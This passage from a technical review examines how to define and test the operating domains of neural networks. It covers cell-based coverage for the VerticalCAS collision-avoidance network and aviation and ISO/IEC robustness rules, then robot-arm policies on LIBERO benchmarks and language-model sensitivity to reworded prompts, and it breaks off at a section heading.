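- The trained network should be stable throughout the ODD under disturbances that are likely in operation, such as sensor noise.
- The trained network should be robust in adverse conditions, which include snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial examples.

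For the last of these, EASA considers formal proofs promising but, for now, apparently limited to local evaluations.

The Concept Paper presents its objectives as a first set and says that they are not yet definitive guidance, so Stefani and colleagues put it too strongly when they write that EASA's guidelines "mandate" complete coverage. EASA can still apply the objectives to a particular certification project. EASA published a newer version, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). This version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems whose human user is remote or absent.

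The industry standard that should supply more of the detail is still a draft. EUROCAE, which develops standards for European aviation, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, have worked on it together since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025. The same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American aviation authority, gave June 2026 as the publication target. But in June 2026 EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group's web page, gives a new target of 31 December 2026.

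### Dividing the domain into cells

VerticalCAS describes an encounter with five variables. Stefani and colleagues use their ranges as the ODD and divide each range into bins.

| Variable | Range | Bins | Width of one bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 30 feet |
| The aircraft's own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 200 feet per minute |
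| The intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 200 feet per minute |
| Time to the closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 1 second |
| Previous advisory | nine options | 9 | one option |

A cell is one combination of bins, so the number of cells is 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000. Covering them all would take a great many simulations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of variables. The method therefore shrinks the domain before it measures coverage. An engineer

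1. groups related variables, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, if this hides no difference that matters for safety,
2. works out how the remaining variables depend on each other,
3. turns these dependencies into constraints, which exclude cells that cannot occur or cannot lead to danger,
4. divides the variables into bins, with narrower bins where a variable has more influence on safety, and
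5. checks which of the remaining cells contain at least one data point, and runs new tests for those that do not.

VerticalCAS has too few variables to need grouping, and Stefani and colleagues kept the bins of each variable equal for simplicity.

In the second step, it matters whether a dependency is statistical or follows from physics. Heavy snow at 15 °C is extremely unlikely, but if every cell must be covered, the unlikely ones must be too. A statistical dependency therefore justifies removing cells only if the authority agrees to ignore improbable ones, whereas a physical dependency can be used to prove that a cell is harmless.

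The first constraint for VerticalCAS is of the physical kind. Two aircraft are in danger if they are within 100 feet of each other vertically at the closest approach. In these scenarios the intruder flies level, and the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, danger is possible only if the difference in altitude is at most

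$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min\big(1500,\ 100+53.3\,\tau\big)\ \text{feet}.$$

For example, ten seconds before the closest approach, the limit is 633 feet, so the method excludes cells with a larger difference. At about 26 seconds or more, it excludes no cells.

The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, because it is below the intruder and descending or above the intruder and climbing. What remains is the set of admissible cells, and the coverage ratio is

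$$r_{\text{cov}}=\frac{\text{admissible cells that contain a data point}}{\text{admissible cells}}.$$

Stefani and colleagues accept only a ratio of 1 as sufficient.

### The coverage reached

The data came from earlier simulations of VerticalCAS and had 1.97 million rows, each recording the variables at one moment.

| Domain | Cells | Cells reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | at most 58,095 | at most 0.1% |
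| One bin each for the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| The same, after both constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The limits in the first row follow from the study's other figures. The intruder's vertical speed never varied, so each of the 6,455 cells can represent at most nine of the original cells, one for each previous advisory.

The data reached so few cells because the earlier simulations visited the same ones repeatedly, about 305 times each on average. If the same number of rows had been distributed at random across the 192,000 cells, only about seven cells would have been empty. Stefani and colleagues had expected low coverage because the simulations were not designed to explore the whole domain.

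Coverage fell after the constraints were applied because they excluded more than two-thirds of the cells that had been reached. The analysis is useful because it lists the 74,415 admissible cells not yet reached, which testers can use to choose the altitudes, speeds and times to simulate next. One new encounter can cover many of these cells because it passes from one to another as the remaining time decreases.

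Other measures of coverage don't give such a list. Stefani and colleagues review two geometric ones. One uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data, so an untested gap in the middle counts as covered. The other adds up the volumes of spheres drawn around each data point, which can give a coverage above 100% because the spheres overlap.

The disadvantage of using cells is that coverage depends on the chosen cell size. With a single bin per variable, one test would cover the whole domain. If each of the three remaining variables had bins half as wide, there would be about 611,000 admissible cells, and the same data would cover between 0.3% and 2.6% of them. Reports of coverage should therefore include the bin widths, just as reports of robust accuracy should include the perturbation budget.

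For the network's measured performance, EASA asks in the Concept Paper only for coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters, a weaker criterion than full coverage. The bins of all five VerticalCAS variables form 19,280 pairs, compared with 55 million cells, and as few as 6,000 tests might be enough. But these tests can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as a small difference in altitude, a fast climb and little time left.

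### Do the reductions remove only harmless cells?

Stefani and colleagues report that their method reduces the space by about 60% without losing any safety-relevant combination. That figure refers to the reduction from 192,000 cells to 76,416. They had already made a much larger reduction by giving two variables a single bin each, which divided the number of cells by 288.

They justify this by noting that the intruder flies level in their scenarios, and that the previous advisory is there to keep the advice consistent and does not describe where the aircraft are. This is reasonable for demonstrating the method, but it leaves a serious gap in the evidence for the declared domain, because a test with a level intruder now counts as a test of every intruder, including one descending at 3,200 feet per minute. If both aircraft could change altitude, they could also close the vertical distance between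 them twice as fast, and the altitude limit would stop excluding cells at about 13 seconds instead of 26.

The previous advisory can also matter a great deal. The ACAS Xu networks, for instance, tended to repeat it even when the intruder was far away. Testing a network with one previous advisory may reveal little about how it behaves with another.

The second constraint is also less safe than the altitude limit. The altitude limit allows for any manoeuvre the aircraft could make in the time left, but the second constraint considers only its current direction, which the system exists to change. Suppose the aircraft is 300 feet below the intruder and slowly descending, 15 seconds before the closest approach. The method drops this cell, so nobody has to test whether the network wrongly advises a climb there. If it advised a climb of 1,500 feet per minute and the pilot followed at once, the aircraft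 would rise about 375 feet and end up only 75 feet from the intruder's altitude.

This second constraint accounts for most of the 60% reduction. The altitude limit, which seems conservative for a level intruder, removes about 20% of the 192,000 cells. The second constraint then halves what is left, which agrees with the reported total of 76,416.

### A covered cell can still contain a failure

A cell counts as covered once a single data point falls inside it, even if the network's advice at that point was wrong. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and call coverage necessary for safety but not sufficient. They compare coverage with Voas and Miller's model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a cell meets only the first of these conditions.

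A correct answer at one tested point does not show that the network is correct in the rest of the cell. If the network gives wrong advice in a tenth of a cell, one random test has a 90% chance of missing the error, and it takes 22 random tests in that cell to have a 90% chance of finding it.

The advisory may also change within a cell without any fault. The correct advisory has to change somewhere between an intruder at the same altitude and one 1,500 feet away. If there is a boundary between two advisories at every combination of the aircraft's vertical speed and the time left, it passes through at least 32 × 60 = 1,920 cells. Testers therefore need a list of acceptable advisories for each cell rather than a single required one.

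A local robustness check answers the question that coverage leaves open, which is whether the output stays acceptable at every point near the tested one. The two fit together neatly on a grid. If we measure each variable in bin widths, an L∞ budget of one half around the centre of a cell covers exactly that cell. A formal proof for every such box would be a proof over regions of input like those for ACAS Xu. Four invented cells show how the combined result could differ from plain coverage:

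| Cell | Test inside the cell | Check of the whole cell | Covered? | Proved acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Not run | No | No |
| B | Unacceptable advisory | Not needed | Yes | No |
| C | Acceptable advisory | Finds an unacceptable one elsewhere in the cell | Yes | No |
| D | Acceptable advisory | Proves that every advisory is acceptable | Yes | Yes |

Coverage is 75%, and 25% of the cells have been proved acceptable. Reporting both figures would show whether the next step should be more tests or a better network. Cell A still needs a test, and the network needs repair in cells B and C.

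Proving robustness in every admissible cell looks feasible for a system this small. At one second per proof, the 76,416 admissible cells would take about 21 hours on one computer, while the original 55 million would take 640 days. For a camera system, a cell such as "light rain at dusk" can't be defined by a range of values for each pixel, so testers could only check robustness around sample images from it.

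Checking each cell separately can also miss disturbances that cross from one cell to the next. An altitude error of 25 feet, though smaller than a 30-foot bin, moves five out of six evenly spread readings into a neighbouring cell. To test robustness to that error, the tester has to compare the advisories on both sides of the cell's edge.

Finally, the ratio weights every cell equally, however rarely aircraft enter it. Stefani and colleagues cite an alternative by Cotroneo and colleagues, who choose tests according to how often each kind of input occurs in use. This method finds common failures sooner but may leave rare and dangerous combinations untested.

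### Inside and outside the declared bounds

A declared domain is most useful if the system works well inside it and fails in a recognisable way outside it. Andrew Lohn argued in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) that neither is certain for deep neural networks. Even on inputs like those in training, well-known image and speech recognisers failed orders of magnitude more often than the critical systems authorities normally certify. As inputs moved further from the training data, performance declined only gradually, so no sharp drop marked the end of the domain.

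A network that is right 99.9% of the time and makes one decision per second is wrong about 3.6 times an hour. For large aircraft, authorities want fewer than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Most wrong outputs would not cause an accident, but the rest of the system would have to catch almost all of those that could. Lohn therefore recommends designing systems that stay safe when the network errs. This argument is weaker for small controllers with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, because proofs can cover whole regions of their input space.

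If performance declines gradually, the edge of the operating region depends on how much loss one accepts. For example, a runway detector might find 99% of runways at a visibility of 10 kilometres and one percentage point fewer for each kilometre of visibility lost. It would meet a 95% requirement down to 6 kilometres and a 90% requirement down to 1 kilometre. Neither distance has to match the visibility in the declared ODD.

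VerticalCAS can at least easily detect when an encounter leaves the ODD, because it can compare five values with their declared ranges. There are no such ranges to check for a camera image, because the ODD is written in human descriptions such as weather and time of day, while the network receives pixels. In tests by Ford and colleagues, JPEG compression that people hardly notice made a network far less accurate on noisy pictures. Most people would put these pictures under "severe noise" with or without compression, so that cell would count as covered even if only the uncompressed pictures had been tested.

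Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that they measure coverage only over the inputs, and not over the network's internal representation, where very different inputs may end up close together and similar ones far apart. An evenly tested ODD can therefore leave parts of the internal representation untested. They regard the two kinds of coverage as complementary and plan to extend their method to the internal representation.

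### What the ISO/IEC standards ask for

Outside aviation, the ISO/IEC 24029 series gives general rules for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3 covers statistical methods, and ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft for comment in December 2025. Both parts use the idea of a domain, which the draft describes as a region of possible inputs, such as a set of attributes with limits. For a formal proof, the developer must also specify in advance exactly how the network should respond to a change, while a statistical test can leave part of this implicit in the choice of data.

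The draft of part 3 asks developers to document

- the intended domain of use,
- the perturbations against which the system should be robust,
- whether the assessment concerns conditions inside or outside that domain, and
- the thresholds that the system must meet, with reasons for choosing them.

The draft illustrates the difference between inputs inside and outside the domain with a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise, a poor microphone and borrowed English words belong to the domain. Austrian German lies outside it, but knowing how the system handles Austrian speakers still helps its users. The proportions of different speakers also matter. If the developer assumed equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the actual speakers are men, average performance may change even though every voice is of a familiar kind.

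For VerticalCAS, the five ranges would be the domain, and an altitude error of up to 25 feet could be a named perturbation. The developer might require that this error lead to an unacceptable advisory in at most one in 10,000 tested states, and would have to justify that number. An intruder 2,000 feet above would be outside the domain. ISO/IEC also calls for comparing each part of the domain with its own threshold, and for testing each perturbation both alone and in meaningful combinations. The data should cover the domain "as much as possible", which is less strict than requiring a coverage ratio of 1.

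Some of the draft's tests limit how far performance may drop, but the drop needs to be read together with the performance itself. With a limit of three percentage points, a system that falls from 60% to 58% would pass and one that falls from 99% to 95% would fail, although the second is far better in both conditions. For methods like the CLEVER score, the draft advises using the results only to compare networks, never as an absolute measure.

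The draft also has a category called reachability for systems that act repeatedly. It covers whether a sequence of outputs can lead to a forbidden state, such as two aircraft within 100 feet of each other. Sampling can miss such sequences, and the draft recommends statistical tests that rely on it only when the network has few possible outputs. VerticalCAS seems to qualify, since it has nine advisories. Neither the coverage ratio nor a proof for each cell shows whether a forbidden state is reachable, because both assess one moment at a time.

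### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but it doesn't specify a metric, a perturbation budget or a level of coverage. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

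The Act applies differently in aviation, through changes to the EU's basic aviation law. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15. The robustness duty for a system like VerticalCAS will therefore depend mainly on what EASA adopts and when.

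## Robot arms under shifted cameras and objects: finding an operating region by test

VerticalCAS describes an encounter with four numbers and the previous advisory, so a developer can declare its operating domain as four ranges and a short list of advisories. It is harder to list the conditions in which a camera-guided robot arm works, and the networks that control the newest arms have billions of parameters, far more than verifiers can handle. Researchers therefore estimate the operating region by running the robot many times, usually in a simulator, and counting successes.

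A network called a vision-language-action policy controls such a robot. It takes camera images, a written instruction and often the arm's joint positions, and returns a short sequence of movements. The arm makes these movements, which changes what the cameras show, and the policy computes the next sequence from the new images. A mistake by the policy therefore changes every later input, unlike a classifier's mistake, which affects only one answer.

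### How a small error grows or dies out

Let e be the distance between the gripper and the path it should follow. A simple model of one step is

$$e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+b,$$

where b is the new error made at each step and a is the share of the old error that remains. If the policy corrects a tenth of any deviation, a is 0.9. If the view from off the path is so unfamiliar that the policy's response pushes the arm further away, a could be 1.1. The table starts from zero error and adds 1 mm per step.

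| a | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 15.9 mm | 1,164 mm |

With a below 1, the error levels off at b/(1 − a), which is 10 mm here. If the gripper can grasp the object with an error of up to 15 mm, the task succeeds. Doubling b to 2 mm raises the final error to 20 mm and the task fails, so even a stable policy can go abruptly from success to failure.

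Most of these policies learn by imitating demonstrations, which mostly show the correct path. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, in some seemingly harmless settings, a policy's loss when it runs can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) states that changing the learning procedure cannot remove this problem, and studies two other remedies: committing to several movements at a time and collecting demonstrations that explore more widely.

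### Success before and after a change

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Many policies complete over 90% of them. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO tasks while changing one of seven things at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the policies, and the last row gives the average drop for all ten in percentage points.

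| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Blur and fog | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| The same without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
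| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| Average loss, ten policies | – | 62.1 | 60.1 | 25.3 | 29.6 | 23.1 | 39.8 | 29.7 |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose hurt performance the most. A second camera on the wrist helps because the test moves only the camera that overlooks the scene.

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest moved the camera 75 degrees around the scene or doubled its distance. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports that a shift of only 15 degrees cut the success rate of a π0-like policy trained from a single viewpoint to 6.3%.

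A camera shift is a perturbation in the usual sense because it changes the image but not the correct movement. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) defines robustness to viewpoint as giving the same distribution of actions for every camera position expected in use, with actions measured relative to the robot's base. Moving the object changes the correct movement too, so a policy whose actions stay the same will fail.

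*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found this kind of failure. When the test changed the positions of objects, OpenVLA's average success fell from 93–99% to zero on all four suites, and π0 did little better. The newer π0.5 averaged between 8% and 38%, so the paper's summary that performance collapses to 0.0% is too sweeping. π0.5's success also varied widely between tasks. On the Spatial suite it averaged 20%, with 98% and 90% success on two tasks and at most 12% on each of the other eight.

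Another test moved objects by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 beyond 0.4. If the units are metres, as is usual in this simulator, these shifts are larger than the "slightly different position" that *LIBERO-PRO* describes. *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?* reports a narrower limit. In its tests, OpenVLA succeeded only when the object was at one of the two positions used in training, and never more than half the time.

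### Altered instructions

Rewording the instruction caused one of the smallest losses, and Fei and colleagues suspected that the policies were ignoring the instruction. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. For example, when told to pick up the butter, the arm picked up the alphabet soup, as in the original task. In *LIBERO-PRO*, an instruction of "xxx" also produced the usual movements. Stable behaviour under rewording is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless testers also try instructions that should change what the arm does.

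But the conclusion that almost all of these policies ignore instructions seems too strong. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.0% of the time on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite, where different tasks share a scene and the policy needs the instruction to determine which one to do.

A later benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives clearer evidence from seven policies run under 22 kinds of disturbance. OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success rate when the instruction contained distracting content, compared with about 65% under the other changes to the wording. The policy therefore does not ignore the instruction, and probably uses it to choose among learned movements when the scene alone does not determine the choice.

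### Two changes at once

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with changes applied singly and in pairs. If two changes cause failures independently, the success rate under both should be roughly the product of the separate rates. The measured rate was below the product for all 15 pairs, and a significance test rejected independence for 12 of them. The largest shortfall was for background and camera. The success rate was 85.75% with only the background changed and 57.3% with only the camera changed, which predicts 49.1% with both changed, but the measured rate was 37.7%.

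Whether a pair of changes does more harm than expected depends on how the expected harm is calculated. Another method is to add the percentage points lost under each change alone. With 97.1% as the normal success rate, only seven of the 15 pairs did worse than this sum predicts. For camera and starting pose, the separate losses add up to more than 97 points, which predicts that the policy never succeeds, but it succeeded 19% of the time. The product is the better baseline for large losses because it cannot fall below zero.

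The recurrence suggests why changes might interact. Suppose a is 0.9, and a camera shift and a blurred image each add 1 mm of error per step in the same direction. Either one alone leaves the gripper 10 mm off, within the 15 mm tolerance, but both together leave it 20 mm off, and the task fails.

### From success rates to an operating region

Let s(c) be the probability of success under conditions c, such as a camera angle and an object position. For a chosen threshold τ, the operating region is

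$$\{c: s(c)\ge\tau\}.$$

To find how much change a robot policy tolerates on one axis, a tester needs its success rates at increasing sizes of change. The five difficulty levels in *LIBERO-Plus* reflect how many of four reference policies solved a task, not the size of the change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *LIBERO-X* that such levels can be biased and are hard to interpret.

Chen and colleagues do set the strength of each disturbance in advance. They report success as a share of each policy's normal rate, and multiplying by that rate gives these success rates for motion blur:

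| Blur | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| Mild | 56% | 65% | about 65% |
| Medium | 26% | 35% | about 65% |
| Strong | 2% | 0.5% | about 65% |

At a 50% threshold, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 tolerate mild blur and TBD-VLA tolerates all three levels. At an 80% threshold, none of them tolerates even mild blur, and the edge of the region lies between no blur and the mildest level tested. Each rate under blur comes from 200 runs, so sampling error alone is up to about seven percentage points either way.

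TBD-VLA's flat curve is odd because the policy loses about 30 points at the mildest setting and almost nothing more at stronger ones. Even under the least harmful of the 22 disturbances, the seven policies kept only 78% of their normal success on average. Running the same test with the disturbance at zero strength would show whether part of the loss comes from the test set-up.

The tolerated ranges on separate axes do not combine into a safe box. The pairwise results for OpenVLA-OFT show this with a threshold of 70%. Four of the six changes pass on their own, but every pair of those four fails:

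| Change | Alone | With new background | With new light | With image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object layout | 71.8% | 57.0% | 57.2% | 44.6% |
| Background | 85.8% | – | 67.1% | 51.1% |
| Light | 82.1% | – | – | 54.0% |
| Image noise | 71.5% | – | – | – |

The recurrence also gives a picture of the region's shape. Suppose that each degree of camera rotation adds 1 mm to the final error and each centimetre of object displacement adds 2 mm. With a tolerance of 15 mm, the arm can cope with 15 degrees of rotation or 7.5 cm of displacement. A box with those two ranges includes the corner where both are at their limit and the error is 30 mm. The real region is the triangle

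$$\text{degrees}+2\times\text{centimetres}\le15,$$

which covers half the box. A safe box would have to be smaller, for example 7.5 degrees by 3.75 cm. If seven kinds of change added up in this way, the region would fill only one part in 5,040 of the box.

Mapping such a region directly takes too many runs. Five settings on each of seven axes make 78,125 combinations, and 200 runs of each would come to 15.6 million. Chen and colleagues made 93,800 runs in total. Wang and colleagues instead add changes cumulatively over five levels. They start with small shifts in position, then widen the shifts, rearrange the scene, introduce unfamiliar objects and finally reword the instruction. The policies they tested succeeded much less often as the changes accumulated. This approach tests combinations with fewer runs, but it follows only one path out of the region and cannot show where the edge lies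 in other directions.

### Does more varied training widen the region?

If the policies have memorised a narrow set of scenes, more varied training should help. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations with new cameras, lights, backgrounds and wording, plus image noise and extra objects.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% |
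| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| All seven kinds | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The gain for camera changes is impressive, but the training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees. The result shows that a policy can learn to work from many viewpoints when the training data include similar ones, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar viewpoints. The training data did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success stayed low when that pose changed. Wang and colleagues point out that this kind of data replays the original movements in altered scenes, so it adds no variety to the movements. For *LIBERO-X*, they had people operate the simulated arm to record 2,520 new demonstrations of 600 tasks.

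Newer policies do much better on the same benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its policy, which uses a model that also predicts how the scene will change, scored 87.8% overall on *LIBERO-Plus*, compared with 85.7% for π0.5. With altered starting poses, the new policy succeeded 96.2% of the time, while none of the ten policies in the 2025 study got much above 50%. The developers made these measurements themselves, and they acknowledge that their method does not by itself solve the problems caused by changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

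A high score on one benchmark does not guarantee a high score on another. In *LIBERO-MOR*, π0.5 succeeded 97.0% of the time without disturbances and 62.7% with them, which was still the best result of the seven policies. On average, blocking part of the camera's view was the most harmful disturbance, followed by errors in the gripper's measured position, and *LIBERO-Plus* includes neither.

### Simulated changes and real ones

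All of the LIBERO results come from a simulator, and a robot in use may meet different disturbances. Wang and colleagues chose simulation because experiments on real robots are expensive and hard to reproduce. They also criticise earlier benchmarks for varying one factor at a time. Someone who bumps into a camera stand may turn the camera by 3 degrees, shake the image and cast a shadow all at once. A test that applies shifts of 15 to 75 degrees separately could therefore exaggerate the camera movement and underestimate the effect of combined disturbances.

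An average over simulated changes is therefore a poor estimate of how often a particular robot will fail. It also weights each kind of change by how many tests the designers included for it, and ten of the 22 disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR* affect the camera image.

The simulated results are more useful for choosing physical tests. If simulated success falls below 80% at a camera shift of about 10 degrees, a tester can concentrate the real robot's trials at shifts just under that, with ordinary variation in light and object position. Fourteen successes in 14 independent trials would show with 95% confidence that the success rate under those conditions is above 80%. A few early failures would suggest that the real robot's success rate drops below 80% at a smaller shift than in simulation.

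## Language models given reworded prompts: separating brittleness from difficulty

Robot policies coped with reworded instructions better than with a moved camera, partly because some of them hardly used the instruction. A large language model depends entirely on the text it receives, called the prompt. Prompt sensitivity is the variation in a model's results across prompts with the same meaning. To measure it, testers have to decide which prompts count as equivalent. They also have to separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the question, because a model may fail a hard question however it is worded.

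### How far apart are two prompts?

A small edit, such as inserting "not", can change the correct answer. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It is only 2 between "hypertension" and "hypotension", which are opposite conditions. Embedding distance, which compares the embeddings of the two texts, can be small between "high blood pressure" and "hypertension", but it may also be small between "hypertension" and "hypotension", because those two terms appear in similar texts.

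In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 12,000 instructions in five ways and measured how far each kind of rewriting moved the embedding. Vague terms such as "roughly" moved it least, by about 0.07 on average, while typos and irregular spacing moved it most, by about 0.36. But people can understand an instruction despite typos, whereas a vague term can change which answers are acceptable. For example, a list of eight cities satisfies a request for "roughly ten" but not for ten.

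When a test has known answers, testers can judge equivalence more directly. Two prompts are equivalent if the same answer is correct for both and neither lacks information needed to find it. This criterion does not measure the size of a change, so testers cannot limit that size as they do for images. Instead, they have to list the kinds of change they made and how heavily they applied each one.

### The spread across formats

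Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, avoided the problem of meaning by leaving the words alone. They changed only capital letters, spacing, the numbering of options and separators such as the colon in "Answer:". If m(p) is a model's accuracy with format p, its spread is

$$\max_p m(p)-\min_p m(p).$$

"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" (2023) tested models of that time on 53 classification tasks, with ten prompt formats for each task. The prompts were few-shot, with the same worked examples in every format. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

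The formats also affected comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would win by at least two points in another format. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so using the same format for every model does not make a comparison fair.

The spread can only grow as testers try more formats. If accuracies are distributed evenly between 60% and 80%, then on average two randomly chosen formats differ by 6.7 points, while the best and worst of ten differ by 16.4. Spreads are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of formats. Sclar and colleagues searched among formats that an ordinary user might choose. Text designed to mislead a model can cause larger failures than this accidental variation.

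### Fifteen changes to a question

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, apply a wider range of changes to existing tests:

| Kind of change | Versions |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos; missing common words such as "of"; split words; merged words; spaces around punctuation; runs of extra spaces |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the text |
| Added text | A persona for the model; an emotional appeal; an explanatory paraphrase |
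| Paraphrase | Different vocabulary; different sentence structure; free rewording |

Some of these changes are large. The default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, so a 20-word question would have about ten. Few people make that many, so the typo results probably overstate the harm from ordinary typing.

GPT-5 compared 2,400 original questions with altered versions to check that the correct answer stayed the same, covering the four types of change most likely to damage meaning. It found five faults, hence the reported preservation rate of 99.8%. The faults came from changes to critical words, such as splitting the phrase "greater than".

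Three human experts checked a smaller set and agreed on only 89% of the pairs. This is hard to reconcile with a fault rate of 0.2%, unless their set included deliberately damaged questions as controls. If more questions became unanswerable than reported, they account for some of the measured brittleness. For a model that normally gets 79% of four-option questions right, every 1% of questions that become unanswerable lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point.

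### What the changes cost

The main tests are six sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent when prompts include no worked examples. The other columns give the percentage points lost under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Unchanged | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
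|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | None |

Putting quotation marks around the question cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about half, from 43.5% to 21.9%. This padding result is the drop of about 21% that Romanou and colleagues highlight, though the loss is 21.6 percentage points, not 21 percent. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so many of the model's answers were probably missing or unreadable rather than wrong. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy even more, from 76.7% to 49.4%.

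GPT-5 lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, and between 3.5 and 5.7 points under every persona, emotional appeal, paraphrase, split word and merged word. Padding hardly affected it. Such similar losses under such different changes suggest a common cause, perhaps in how the model gave its answers in those runs, but this cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the published averages.

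Combining changes can reduce performance much more than making a single change, as it did for the robot policies. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about 45 points, and the result depended on which change came first.

On HumanEval, a test in which the model completes Python code, word-level changes to the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model often copied the altered words into its code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number". A person can still read "numbe r" as "number", but it is not a valid name in Python, so it is debatable whether the change preserves the meaning of the task.

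### When one change reorders the models

Among the six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking in 63% of cases. For example, Qwen3 8B scores 78.5% on the unaltered test and Qwen3 4B scores 75.7%, but with added quotation marks the 8B model scores 62.0% and the 4B model 68.5%. Someone choosing between the two based on the unaltered test could pick the one that does worse on messy inputs.

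The 63% includes every reordering, however slight. Rank correlation, which is 1 for two identical orders, shows how much the rankings moved. If two adjacent models in a ranking of six swap places, it falls to 0.94. The average was 0.91 for changes to spaces around punctuation, which is equivalent to one or two such swaps. It was lower for changes to quotation marks (0.67) and line breaks (0.63). So in many of the 63% of cases, the change may have only swapped two models with nearly equal scores.

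### Splitting the variance

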